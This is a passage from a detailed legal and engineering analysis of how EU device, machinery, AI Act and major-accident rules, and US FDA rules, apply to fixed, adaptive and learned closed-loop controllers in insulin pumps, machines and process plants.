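If a company retrains a frozen controller and installs the new weights by software update, it has changed the design, and the exemption ends if the change is significant. The same should hold if the company pools data from thousands of pumps, trains a new version overnight and sends it to all of them, even though the wearer may see no difference between this and a pump that learns on its own. Minor corrections should not end the exemption. The recital refers to an unchanged design, but the article takes precedence and requires a significant change.

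These rules favour self-adjustment over tested updates. At Yokkaichi, engineers replaced the learned controller with a more stable version after its first run. A company that did the same with a pre-2028 product might lose the European exemption and have to meet all the high-risk requirements. A competitor whose controller changed its own weights in use could remain exempt for as long as it sold the model, even though its device would be harder to test and would differ more from the version examined before sale.

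## Which EU rules apply to controllers in medical devices?

A closed-loop controller that treats a patient falls under some of the EU's strictest product rules, whether or not it is an AI system. The rules come from the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which has applied since May 2021 and sorts devices by risk into classes I, IIa, IIb and III. Wheelchairs are in class I, hearing aids in IIa, ventilators in IIb and pacemakers in III. Manufacturers can certify most class I devices themselves but need a notified body for the higher classes.

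### Rule 22

Annex VIII of the MDR contains 22 classification rules, and when several apply to a device, the strictest one determines its class. Under Rule 22, powered treatment devices are in class III if they have a built-in diagnostic function that "significantly determines the patient management by the device". The rule lists closed-loop systems and automated external defibrillators as examples. An ordinary insulin pump is normally in class IIb, because a mistake in delivering insulin is hazardous. If an algorithm sets the pump's dose from glucose readings, the system moves up to class III.

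Rule 22 does not distinguish between types of algorithm. The MiniMed 780G uses a PID formula and CamAPS FX adapts to its wearer, but the rule covers both because each system treats the patient according to its own measurements. Running the algorithm on a phone doesn't lower the class, because software that drives a device is in the same class as that device.

The rule depends on whether the control loop includes the patient. A pump's internal controller, which holds its motor at the right speed, falls outside the rule because measuring a motor isn't a diagnosis. A dosing app that only advises its user falls under Rule 11, which puts software in class III only if its advice could lead to death or irreversible harm. Medtronic's adaptive brain stimulator would be in class III even without its sensing function, because all powered implants are.

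### What class III requires

A notified body reads the technical files for a representative sample of class IIa and most class IIb devices, and for every class III device. The manufacturer must show that the device meets the safety and performance requirements in Annex I of the MDR. Among other things, the device must limit the danger from any single fault, and if it delivers a drug, it must prevent or signal a dangerous error in the amount. The Omnipod 5 recalls show that the second requirement can be hard to meet, since the FDA warned that the leaks might not trigger an alert.

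Annex I also requires software to work repeatably. Hogan Lovells' *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU* points out that no learning device could comply if repeatability meant identical outputs under identical conditions. A more workable interpretation counts the controller's stored settings among the conditions. If a tester restores a self-tuning pump's earlier gain and estimates and replays the same glucose readings, the pump will command the same doses. An online-learning controller can pass the same test if it saves its weights and doesn't experiment at random. Under this interpretation, the manufacturer has to record the settings as well as the sensor readings.

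The MDR generally requires a clinical investigation, meaning a study in patients, before a class III device goes on sale. A manufacturer that has modified its own product can avoid a new study by showing that the new version is equivalent to the old one. The MDR lists software algorithms among the features to compare. Under guidance from 2020, manufacturers compare the algorithms' working principles and clinical performance, not their code. Suppose a company replaced a model predictive algorithm with the 11-kilobyte network that gave almost the same doses. The network performs much like the original but works on a different principle. A cautious notified body would probably want a new study, because most of the evidence of similarity came from past data. Adding self-adjustment to a fixed controller is a clearer case for a new study, since the device's behaviour would then depend on its history.

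Even a good study can be too short to reveal slow drift, so the duties that apply after sale matter more for adaptive controllers than for fixed ones. The manufacturer must keep collecting clinical data and update a safety report at least once a year. It must also report any statistically significant rise in minor incidents or expected side effects that could change the balance of benefit and risk. Tracking these trends could reveal harm that individual wearers don't report, such as a rise in mild episodes of low blood sugar across thousands of insulin pump users.

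The MDR's rule on changes fits adaptive controllers less well. Under section 4.10 of Annex IX, a manufacturer needs the notified body's approval for any change to an approved device that could affect its safety or performance. The notified body then decides whether to add the change to the existing certificate or require a new assessment. A retrained version of a frozen controller is clearly such a change. But CamAPS FX keeps recalculating its wearer's insulin sensitivity, and nobody could sell such a product if each recalculation needed approval. As with planned changes under the AI Act, it is sensible to read the approval as covering the recalculation procedure and its limits. That reading is harder to defend for an online-learning controller.

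### The standard for controllers that regulate the body

The MDR sets goals and leaves most engineering detail to technical standards. The standard for these devices is IEC 60601-1-10, which the International Electrotechnical Commission published in 2007 and last amended in 2020. It covers the development of controllers that regulate something in the patient's body, such as glucose, temperature or blood pressure. It applies to linear, non-linear and adaptive controllers and to neural networks. The standard is voluntary, but a manufacturer that doesn't follow it must persuade the notified body that its own method is as good.

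Under the standard, the manufacturer specifies how the loop should respond, using measures such as overshoot, settling time and the error that remains after settling. It analyses disturbances and faults, and designs a fallback mode for when automatic control can't continue. The device also has to log the main variables in the loop. The manufacturer then tests whether the complete system, including the patient, behaves as specified.

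A fixed controller needs one set of response figures for each type of patient. In the simplified insulin pump, glucose normally settles 10 mg/dL above the target and gets 95% of the way there in four steps, or 20 minutes. The self-tuning version matches those figures only when its estimate of the patient's insulin sensitivity is right. If the estimate is twice the true value, glucose settles 17 mg/dL above the target and takes seven steps to get 95% of the way there. The manufacturer of an adaptive controller therefore has to specify the response as a range and justify the largest estimation error that range allows for. It also has to decide how large an error should trigger the fallback mode, which in an insulin pump is usually a programmed background rate.

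### What the AI Act adds

A notified body must always assess a Class III device, so a closed-loop treatment device that counts as an AI system will normally be high-risk under the AI Act. Whether the high-risk rules apply therefore depends mainly on whether the device meets the definition of an AI system, which is unclear for the model predictive and self-tuning controllers that dominate the insulin delivery market.

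Devices that a hospital makes for its own patients aren't high-risk under the AI Act if they meet the MDR's conditions, because they then need no notified body. A hospital could build a learned controller for its own ventilators without meeting the Act's high-risk requirements, but a company selling the same program would have to meet them.

The main guide to how the two laws fit together is MDCG 2025-6, a set of 36 questions and answers from June 2025. Representatives of the EU's member states endorsed it through the Medical Device Coordination Group and the AI Board, but it isn't binding. MDCG (2025) encourages manufacturers to use one technical file and one quality management system for both laws. The notified body checks compliance with both in the same assessment.

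| Subject | What device law already requires | What the AI Act adds for a controller |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Finding and reducing risks throughout the device's life | Risks to fundamental rights and from biased data |
| Quality management | A documented system from design to after-sale care | Procedures for managing data and AI records |
| Data | Sound clinical data from suitable patients | Similar standards for training data |
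| Testing | Technical tests and clinical evaluation | Metrics and probability thresholds set in advance |
| Records | Tracing each device from factory to user | Automatic logs of what the controller did |
| Instructions | Purpose, performance, limits and risks | Help with interpreting the outputs |
| Human oversight | Safe design first, then alarms, then warnings | Limits that the system cannot override |
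| Cybersecurity | Protection against unauthorised access | Protection against corrupted training data and models |
| Monitoring after sale | Collecting data and reporting incidents | Checking for interactions with other AI systems |

The rows on risk management, quality management and instructions mostly repeat existing requirements for medical devices. A company that already makes class III devices would have to extend its documents but rarely change the controller. Fundamental rights seldom raise separate questions for a device that only regulates glucose, except whether it works equally well for different groups of patients.

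For learned controllers, the AI Act's data rules add to what the MDR requires. Under the MDR, a notified body can ask whether the people in a trial resemble the intended users. Under the AI Act, it can ask the same about the people whose records were used to train the controller. Suppose a company trained an insulin network almost entirely on data from adults and then sold it for teenagers. A small trial in teenagers might go well by luck, but the training records would show few of the rapid changes in insulin sensitivity that come with puberty.

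The AI Act requires a record of how each pump behaved, which goes beyond the requirement in medical device law to trace where it went. This logging duty adds less in engineering than in law, because manufacturers that follow IEC 60601-1-10 already log the loop's main variables. For an adaptive controller, a useful log also has to include the controller's estimates and gains.

MDCG treats human oversight as a form of risk control and warns against assuming that a stop button is always safe. For example, a highly autonomous surgical device should not allow a person to intervene at a critical point if that would leave the patient at risk. Stopping a ventilator can also harm the patient, as can stopping an insulin pump, though more slowly, because a wearer without insulin can develop ketoacidosis. For such devices, good oversight means a safe fallback mode. The requirement for limits that the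 system can't override matches the engineers' hard limit on an adaptive controller's settings. In the simplified pump, a cap of 9 on the gain would meet this requirement if the estimator can't change the cap.

Some of the Act's additions do little for devices that patients use at home. One addition MDCG lists is monitoring by "deployers", meaning organisations or people who use an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional use. A hospital running a closed-loop anaesthesia machine would have to monitor it and tell the manufacturer about problems. A person wearing an insulin pump has no such duty, so the manufacturer has to find the problems itself.

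The duty to check for interactions with other AI systems seems relevant to insulin systems, whose sensor, algorithm and pump may come from three companies, but it would not cover a sensor without AI. When FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors gave falsely low readings, the danger to pump users came from an interaction between products, whatever software the sensors contained. Ordinary device law has to deal with such faults.

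Under the Digital Omnibus on AI, an AI system that satisfies the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a general law on the security of digital products, now also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. The Cyber Resilience Act doesn't cover medical devices, so their manufacturers must demonstrate compliance with the AI Act's requirements directly.

### Planned changes under two laws

The AI Act exempts changes that a manufacturer determined in advance from a new assessment. The MDR has no such exemption, but MDCG takes the view that a planned change is not a change to the certified device under the MDR if a notified body checked it during the first assessment. The manufacturer has to describe the device's initial performance and explain how it will validate and manage later changes.

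Hogan Lovells welcomes this interpretation but doubts that every notified body will follow it. Notified bodies can face liability for changes they should have assessed, and non-binding guidance might not protect them in court. This uncertainty matters most for a company that wants to retrain a frozen controller on a fixed schedule, every few months. Under the AI Act, one approval could cover the whole schedule, but under the MDR a strict notified body could insist on reviewing each new version.

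Parts of MDCG 2025-6 are out of date, and the two boards do not appear to have published a successor by early December 2026. The document gives 2 August 2027 as the date when the high-risk rules reach medical devices, but that date has since moved to 2 August 2028. It also applies the exemption for older products to each device, whereas the Omnibus, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), applies it to the whole model. The Omnibus requires the Commission to publish, by 1 August 2027, new guidelines on combining the AI Act with product laws. Guidance on monitoring after sale is due a month later.

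To prevent a shortage of assessors, the Omnibus also lets notified bodies that already assess medical devices check AI requirements, if their competence to do so has been assessed. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

### The dispute over Section B

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Omnibus, which would have delayed the AI Act's high-risk requirements for medical devices but kept the devices in Section A, where those requirements apply directly. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), published on 16 December as COM(2025) 1023, would broadly revise the MDR and its companion law on laboratory tests. It would also move both laws from Section A to Section B, so that the AI requirements would apply to devices only through device law.

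In *EU Commission MDR/IVDR includes changes to medical device software classification*, Al-Faruque (2026) reports that Nada Alkhayat, a policy officer at the Commission, said the revision aimed to keep device law as the main safety framework for medical AI and reduce duplication. In the same article, Sebastian Fischer of TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, said the AI Act's requirements would in effect move into Annex I of the MDR. The European Parliament's *Simplifying and reducing the burden of the rules on medical devices* (2025) puts the expected savings from the whole revision at €3.3 billion a year but gives no separate figure for the change to AI rules.

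The same proposal would fix the MDR's rule on changes. According to Baker McKenzie (2025), notified bodies would have to distinguish between changes that need no prior notice, those that need notice but no approval, and those that need approval. Where appropriate, a manufacturer and its notified body would agree on a change control plan. The European Commission gives routine software updates as an example of what a plan could cover. Baker McKenzie expects a delay before manufacturers benefit, because notified bodies would first have to rewrite their procedures and contracts. These plans would help makers of adaptive and retrained controllers whichever section of the AI Act lists the MDR, so legislators could adopt them without moving the MDR to Section B.

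On 26 March 2026 Parliament adopted its negotiating position on the Omnibus, which also moved medical devices to Section B. Olbrechts (2026), in *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, defends that position for MedTech Europe, the European medical technology trade association. He argues that the requirements on oversight, data and logging would all remain, and that medical device specialists would assess them together with the clinical risk. One of his examples is an AI glucose monitor, where the danger to the patient can't be separated from the device. He concedes the plan's main weakness, which is that neither set of rules may clearly apply while the Commission writes the new ones. He proposes adding specific AI requirements to Annex I of the MDR quickly, with clear dates.

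The Council, which represents the member states, wanted medical devices to stay in Section A, and the deal of 7 May 2026 kept them there. MedTech Europe complains in *AI Act deal lands* (2026) that industrial AI won an exemption after sustained pressure from Germany but medical devices did not. The final Omnibus moved only machinery to Section B.

The new Article 2(13) gives medical devices a narrower concession. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product law allows the AI Act's duties to be limited. The power covers the technical requirements in Articles 9 to 15 and most duties of manufacturers, importers and distributors in Articles 17 to 25. Parliament or the Council can block the Commission's decision within three months, or six if they extend the period.

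For controllers in medical devices, the AI Act's requirements on risk management and quality management are the strongest candidates for relief, because the MDR's requirements are so similar. Logging is a weak candidate because Article 2(13) compares the AI Act with requirements in EU law, and IEC 60601-1-10, which provides for logs, is a voluntary standard. The AI Act's rules on training data should also continue to apply, because the MDR has no close equivalent.

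MedTech Europe did not accept the concession as a solution. It asked legislators to use the revision of the MDR to apply all high-risk AI requirements through device law, without a second conformity assessment. The TÜV-Verband, which represents Germany's technical inspection companies, disagreed. In *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (September 2026), it warned against a "Sektor-Exit", the removal of a whole industry from the AI Act under the guise of the MDR reform.

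Both associations have money at stake. MedTech Europe's members pay for assessments, while the TÜV companies sell them, as do the members of TIC Council, the international trade body for testing and certification. These interests are a reason to look at the specific duties in dispute, though they don't make either argument wrong. A closed-loop insulin system would remain in class III under either section and would still need a clinical investigation and a full review by a notified body. It is uncertain whether device law would contain equally strict rules on training data, logs and limits that the controller can't override, and when those rules would apply.

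Parliament's public health committee has approved its version of the revision. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that this version largely keeps the Commission's proposal. The TÜV-Verband criticised the committee's text for reducing independent checks and creating exemptions from the AI Act, which suggests the move to Section B survived in some form. On 25 November, Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that Parliament would vote on the revision in December.

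The Council adopted its own negotiating position on 8 December 2026. In a statement that day, *Medizinprodukte*, TÜV-Verband welcomed parts of it but warned of safety gaps from fewer independent checks and weaker AI requirements. It proposed lighter and cheaper assessments for manufacturers with a proven quality record, instead of lower requirements for everyone. If the criticism is accurate, the member states have moved away from the position they defended in May, but it is unclear from the statement whether they would use Section B or reduce the AI duties in another way.

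Parliament and the Council have not yet agreed on a single text, so medical devices remain in Section A. The Commission therefore has to prepare its decision under Article 2(13) for products that may soon leave that section. If the final law moves the MDR to Section B, the decision would no longer affect medical devices, because Article 2(13) offers relief only where a Section A law gives equivalent protection.

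## Which EU rules apply to controllers in machines and process plants?

From 20 January 2027, the main EU law for machines is the Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023). It replaces a 2006 directive that has no provisions on machine learning. Some copies still give 14 January as the start date. IBF Solutions, which sells machine-safety software, explains that the drafters miscalculated several dates and that a correction of 4 July 2023 changed them. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) gives the corrected date.

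The Machinery Regulation broadly defines a machine as a powered assembly of linked parts, at least one of which moves. This includes industrial robots, presses and forklifts, while other laws cover household appliances, aircraft and most road vehicles. A chemical plant or power station is rarely sold as a single product, so process plants are governed more by engineering standards, major-accident law and one entry in the AI Act.

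Most machine makers check their own products. Annex I lists the exceptions in two parts. Makers of products in Part A must always use a notified body. Makers of products in Part B, such as hand-loaded metal presses, need one only if they haven't fully applied harmonised standards covering all the relevant requirements. Two of the six categories in Part A concern machine learning.

### What counts as "self-evolving"?

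Those two categories cover safety components, and systems built into machines, that ensure safety functions and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". The Regulation defines a safety function as one that carries out a protective measure and whose failure could increase a risk. It does not define "self-evolving".

The category covers only safety functions, so it excludes most closed-loop controllers, regardless of how engineers built them. In a robot cell, a neural network that detects a person and stops the arm performs a safety function and can fall into the category, but a network that moves the arm along its path does production work and cannot. The AI Act defines safety components more broadly, because it also includes components whose failure endangers people.

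A safety function that keeps learning in use clearly evolves, but whether a frozen one does is disputed. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, argues that it does, because the unpredictability that concerns regulators comes from training and remains when training stops. Intertek cites no official text and sells the assessments that its reading would require, but the Regulation gives that reading some support. Recital 54 justifies the outside check by "data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity", and a frozen network has at least the first two. Recital 55 exempts software that is "incapable of learning or evolving, and programmed only to execute certain automated functions". A frozen network can't learn in use, but engineers trained it instead of programming it, so it may meet only the first half of that description.

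The ordinary meaning of the words favours the opposite view, since a frozen network's behaviour doesn't evolve. Elsewhere the Regulation links the phrase to change after sale by requiring the maker to assess hazards that could arise during the machine's life from an "intended evolution" of its behaviour, which a frozen network doesn't have. On this reading the category covers almost nothing, because few makers would let a protective function keep learning on the factory floor, but legislators may have included it as a precaution.

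The wording therefore seems to cover only online learning, but it isn't clear enough for a manufacturer to rely on. The experts drafting the official guide hold a "wide variety of positions" on AI-powered safety functions, according to the Machinery Regulation Editorial Group's *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026). IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that four chapters of the official guide had been approved by November 2026, but not the one on AI. Even the finished guide won't be binding, as the Commission confirmed at the *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026).

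Self-tuning controllers change their own behaviour, but they use a classical formula to do it, and the Regulation doesn't define machine learning. An estimator that repeats a simple regression probably falls outside Annex I. Annex III, which contains the safety requirements, has special rules for control systems with "self-evolving behaviour or logic". Those rules don't mention machine learning, so they could apply to a self-tuning controller even if it needs no notified body.

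| Controller performing a safety function | Notified body always required? | Special rules for self-evolving control systems? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed or gain-scheduled | No | No |
| Model predictive, with a constant hand-built model | No | No |
| Self-tuning | Probably not | Arguably |
| Frozen learned | Disputed, probably not | Disputed, probably not |
| Online-learning | Yes | Yes |

An outside check may still be needed where the middle column has a "no". Part B lists "logic units to ensure safety functions", so a maker who sells a conventional safety controller separately needs a notified body if standards don't cover it fully.

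### Requirements for control systems

Section 1.2.1 of Annex III applies to every machine's control system. A fault in the system's hardware or logic must not lead to a hazardous situation, and its parameters must not change "in an uncontrolled way" where that could be dangerous. The maker must also prevent dangerous changes to settings or rules, whether an operator or the machine itself makes them, including while the machine is learning.

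A crane may have a self-tuning controller that damps the swing of its load. If the controller's estimate of the cable length is wrong, its new settings may make the swing grow. Section 1.2.1 requires the maker to prevent this, and the obvious method is a hard limit on the settings. The duty is the same whether the estimate comes from a regression or a neural network.

Control systems with self-evolving behaviour that are designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy must meet three further requirements. They must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space. People must be able to correct the machine at all times. The system must also be able to record data on its safety software's decisions, and the data must be kept for a year.

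The Regulation's rules on later changes are lenient. A change counts as a "substantial modification" only if the maker did not plan it, it creates a hazard or increases a risk, and it requires new guards, protective devices or measures for stability or strength. Adjustments that a self-tuning controller makes as planned don't count. An unplanned retraining that makes a robot arm move more abruptly doesn't count either if the existing guards still suffice.

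A company that builds a machine for its own use has the same duties as one that builds machines to sell, but hospitals that make their own medical devices have more freedom.

### The move to Section B

The Digital Omnibus, which the European Parliament and Council adopted in July 2026, moved machinery to Section B of Annex I to the AI Act. The Act still determines which AI systems in machines are high-risk, but its requirements for these systems and the duties of their providers and deployers no longer apply directly. Besides the classification rule, the parts of the Act that still apply are mainly a provision on real-world testing and the final provisions.

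The Commission must replace the lost requirements by adding new ones to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. It will do so through delegated acts, which Parliament or the Council can block. The new requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules on risk management, data, documentation, logging, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must also reflect its rules on quality management, log retention, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents.

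These additions will cover some controllers that perform no safety function, such as a learned controller that drives the ram of a hand-loaded metal press. The controller is a safety component under the AI Act because its failure could crush a hand, and the press is in Part B of the machinery list, which is enough for high-risk status under the Commission's draft guidelines. Annex I does not list industrial robots, so a learned controller that only moves a robot's arm would normally not be high-risk, even if the arm is just as dangerous.

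Until machinery law has its own AI standards, makers may use those developed for the AI Act. A high-risk system that complies with them is presumed to meet the AI requirements in Annex III as well. But most of the AI Act's standards are still in development. Existing machinery standards are little help either. The European Commission told its expert group in April that a review of about 670 of them was nearly complete, and that it would restrict their legal effect where they do not cover new requirements such as AI safety.

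### The case for the move and the unions' objection

Machine makers wanted to avoid meeting two sets of rules for one product. PlasticPortal's *VDMA calls on the EU to reduce bureaucracy in the implementation* quotes Hartmut Rauen of VDMA, the German machine makers' association, on "burdensome double regulation". CECIMO's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* criticizes "a double or even triple layer" and names AI-based safety functions in machinery as an example. The two laws do overlap, since both cover logs, human correction and changes after sale.

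The size of the burden is uncertain. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), from a technology industry association, says the move saves a typical small or medium-sized company up to €600,000 in the first year. ZVEI's *Q&A zur industriellen KI und Merger im AI Omnibus* (2026), from the German electrical industry's association, cites a Commission estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 in extra costs where companies can use existing systems such as risk management, though ZVEI expects higher costs. DIGITALEUROPE's figure is roughly 15 to 25 times the Commission's, and the two may not count the same things. The phrase "double conformity assessment" is also an exaggeration, because for products in Section A the AI Act adds its requirements to the existing product assessment instead of creating a second one.

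During the negotiations, VDMA advised legislators to keep the original provisions if they couldn't agree on a substantial simplification, because a "halfway solution" might cause more confusion than it removed.

The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) opposed the move. Its *AI Omnibus deal weakens worker safety protections* (2026) argues that the move was unnecessary because the AI Act already has mechanisms against duplication. Ståhl and Romani, writing for ETUC, say that the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent AI-specific obligations, so the move leaves a gap until the Commission acts. In their example of a forklift failure, no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system caused it.

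Moving machinery out of Section A removes no protection before 2 August 2028, because the AI Act's high-risk rules for products would not have applied before then anyway. The claim that the move creates a temporary gap is therefore weak. Workers will lose protection if the Commission is late or writes weaker rules, because the Omnibus has no provision to restore the AI Act's requirements.

The Regulation already requires an outside check for self-evolving safety functions and records of their decisions, so the claim that it has no equivalent obligations is too broad. ETUC's *‘Don’t Stop Me Now’*, written against industry requests to delay the Regulation, praises it for requiring independent assessment of machinery that uses AI in safety-related functions. But both protections apply only to "self-evolving" functions, and the meaning of that term is disputed. The forklift's detector would most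 likely be a frozen network, which on the narrow reading would not automatically get either protection. If the forklift maker buys the detector as a separate product, Part B covers it as a device for detecting people, and a notified body must check it unless harmonised standards cover it fully. If the maker builds the detector into the forklift, it may be able to assess the detector without a notified body.

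The unions are also right that the existing rule on records does little to help workers. It makes the data available only to a national authority that gives reasons for its request, and only to show that the machine complies. A safety representative investigating an accident has no right to the data under that rule.

A more lasting loss is Article 26 of the AI Act, which requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system at work, and to assign competent people to oversee it. The Omnibus doesn't list Article 26 among the rules that the Commission must carry over, and machinery law regulates makers more than employers. General EU law on workplace safety still requires employers to consult workers about new technology, which replaces part of Article 26 but not its specific rules on oversight.

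### Process control and safety systems

Pressure equipment law, which is in Section A, covers vessels, boilers and their protective devices when a company sells them. It does not cover an industrial installation that its user assembles on site from such parts. If an owner later adds a learned controller, there may be no new product to assess.

Engineers therefore keep the process control system separate from the safety system. The process control system keeps levels, temperatures and pressures near their targets. The safety system has its own sensors, logic and valves, and acts only when a measurement passes a dangerous limit, usually by shutting something down. At Yokkaichi, the learned controller ran the column but could not override the interlocks.

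The basic standard for safety systems is IEC 61508, which the International Electrotechnical Commission first published in the late 1990s and revised in 2010. It grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL). IEC 61511 applies the same approach to process plants. Both standards are voluntary, but following them is the usual way to show good practice.

| Level | Needed at most once a year: chance of failing when needed | Needed more often or continuously: dangerous failures per hour |
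|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ |

Suppose a petrol tank's level control fails dangerously once in ten years, and the owner wants no more than one overflow in 5,000 years. The safety system may then fail at most once in every 500 times it is needed, which is SIL 2. This calculation depends on how often the control system fails, regardless of how it works. Under IEC 61508, engineers may not assume that a control system fails dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours (about eleven years) unless they build it to the standard for safety systems.

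It may be hard to justify assuming that a learned controller will fail as rarely as once in ten years. Four years without a failure, roughly the record at Yokkaichi, rule out only failure rates above about 0.75 a year, with 95% confidence. If the tank's controller did fail that often, the SIL 2 system would allow an overflow about every 670 years. Meeting the target would then require a safety system that fails no more than about once in 3,750 demands, which is SIL 3. An owner can therefore allow for uncertainty about a learned controller by buying a better safety system.

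This works only if the control and safety systems fail independently. Suppose one in twenty of the original control failures comes from a faulty sensor that the safety system also uses. Overflows would then occur about every 190 years instead of every 5,000, even with a conventional controller. The safety system also has to work when needed, and the independent switch at Buncefield failed to work.

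### AI inside the safety system

Using a learned program as the safety system itself is much harder. IEC 61508 deals with software mainly by prescribing how engineers specify, write and test it, and a neural network has no written logic for a reviewer to follow. The 2010 edition recommends against using AI to correct faults in safety software above SIL 1. If engineers relied on testing alone, by the 3/n rule they would need 3,000 realistic demands without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a program fails on fewer than one in 1,000 demands, the threshold for SIL 3. For a program that works continuously, the SIL 2 threshold is one dangerous failure in a million hours. Showing that a program meets it would take about 340 years of failure-free operation, though those hours could be spread across many identical units.

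ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, describes how to combine AI with functional safety. It distinguishes AI used inside a safety function, AI used as a tool for developing one, and AI used elsewhere in the equipment. It also sorts the technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology under existing standards. Class II needs additional methods, which are available. For Class III, no known set of methods gives enough assurance.

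A self-tuning controller with a few bounded settings could plausibly be in Class I, and a small frozen network that engineers can verify in Class II. An unrestricted online-learning controller would be in Class III. The existing standards are enough for an AI controller of any class if it is outside the safety function and adequately separated from it, as at Yokkaichi. The report allows an untested technology in a plant if conventional protection limits what the technology can do.

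TR 5469 is a technical report and contains no requirements, so a maker can't claim to comply with it. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is a technical specification in three parts, covering requirements, guidance and examples. It would give notified bodies something more definite to assess, but following a technical specification doesn't by itself give a presumption of conformity with EU law.

### Critical infrastructure

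Annex III, point 2 of the AI Act covers AI systems intended for use as safety components in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Chemical works, refineries and steel mills are not on the list. Recital 55's examples of safety components are systems that monitor water pressure and systems that control fire alarms in cloud computing centres.

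This entry applies even without a product sale or a third-party assessment. A utility that develops an AI safety component for its own network counts as the component's provider and must meet the high-risk requirements from 2 December 2027. It assesses its own system, without a notified body.

If a European power station used the combustion controller that Zhan and colleagues developed, it would be debatable whether the controller was a safety component. The station's owner would use it to save fuel and reduce emissions, so it isn't "intended" as a safety component in the usual sense. But Article 6(1b) may still make it one if its failure would endanger health and safety. The owner has a good argument that it wouldn't if a conventional safety system reliably shuts the boiler down before a failure becomes dangerous.

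Moving machinery to Section B creates another uncertainty. An AI system that shuts down a gas turbine can be high-risk both as part of a machine and as part of the electricity supply. For products in Section A, the Omnibus specifies which assessment procedure to follow in such cases. It has no such rule for Section B, so it is unclear whether the turbine's maker must meet the AI Act's requirements directly in December 2027 or only the machinery version of them in August 2028.

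### Major-accident law

Directive 2012/18/EU, or Seveso III, applies to chemical plants and other sites that hold more than set amounts of dangerous substances. For liquefied flammable gases such as butadiene, the lower tier begins at 50 tonnes and the upper tier at 200. If the Yokkaichi plant were in the EU, the directive would probably cover it, but the AI Act's high-risk rules probably would not. The reverse is often true of coal-fired power stations, because the AI Act's high-risk list includes electricity supply but Seveso III does not list coal.

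The operator of a covered site must take all necessary measures to prevent major accidents and limit their consequences. It must tell the authorities which substances it has and write a prevention policy. An upper-tier operator must also prepare an emergency plan and a safety report that identifies possible major accidents and shows that the plant is adequately safe and reliable. Inspectors visit upper-tier sites at least once a year and lower-tier sites every three years, unless the authority has set other intervals based on a systematic risk assessment.

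These duties apply to a learned controller because of its effect on the plant, although none of them refers to AI. Before making a change that could significantly affect major-accident hazards, the operator must review its policy, its safety management system and, at an upper-tier site, its safety report. Connecting a learned controller to the valves of a butadiene column could be such a change, as could replacing one PID loop with another that fails differently. The operator cannot hold a review each time an adaptive controller changes a setting, so it would have to review the limits on those settings in advance.

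## How does the US Food and Drug Administration treat fixed and adaptive controllers?

A manufacturer can find out which US rules apply to a medical controller without deciding whether it is an AI system. The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines a medical device by its purpose, which includes treating disease and affecting how the body works. A PID formula and a neural network that dose insulin are both medical devices because both are meant to treat disease. The FDA then puts each type of device in class I, II or III according to its risk.

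The Act excludes some software that only makes recommendations to health professionals, provided they can review the basis for each recommendation themselves, but the exclusion doesn't cover a controller that commands a pump.

Most closed-loop devices reach the US market by one of three routes.

| Route | Used for | What the manufacturer has to show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) notification | Mostly class II devices | The device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale |
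| De Novo request | New types of device with low or moderate risk | Rules written for that type can make it reasonably safe and effective |
| Premarket approval | Class III devices | The device's own evidence shows that it is reasonably safe and effective |

A device is substantially equivalent to an older one if it has the same intended use and is as safe and effective. Its technology may differ, as long as the differences don't raise different questions of safety and effectiveness.

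### Guidance on closed-loop devices

The FDA's 2023 guidance on physiologic closed-loop control covers devices that use feedback from a sensor measuring the patient's body to automatically adjust or maintain a physiological variable by delivering or removing energy or a substance. Like the EU's Rule 22, this definition requires the patient to be part of the loop and covers any kind of algorithm. The guidance isn't binding and doesn't determine a device's class. It advises manufacturers on what to design for, test and report when they apply to sell a device.

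The FDA sorts hazards by whether they come from the patient, the device or the user. Patient hazards include changes in a person's response to treatment and the effects of other treatments, including those delivered by other closed-loop controllers. For example, a controller that gives a drug to maintain blood pressure may have to counteract a second controller that deepens anaesthesia, because anaesthetics can lower blood pressure.

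Device hazards include sensor errors, delays, lost connections and pumps that deliver more or less than the commanded amount. A sensor accurate enough for a person to read may not be accurate enough to drive a controller. If a manufacturer builds a loop around a device already on sale, the FDA recommends also studying that device's recalls and injury reports. Such a review should find faults like the falsely low readings from FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors.

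Users may trust the automation too much, watch the patient less closely and lose the skill to take over. A closed loop can also hide that a patient is getting worse. Suppose a patient is bleeding internally and a controller keeps the blood pressure normal by giving more and more of a drug. The pressure alarm never sounds. The FDA therefore recommends that devices display current and past doses and warn the user when they approach their limits, for example when a pump has run at its maximum rate for longer than expected without reaching the target.

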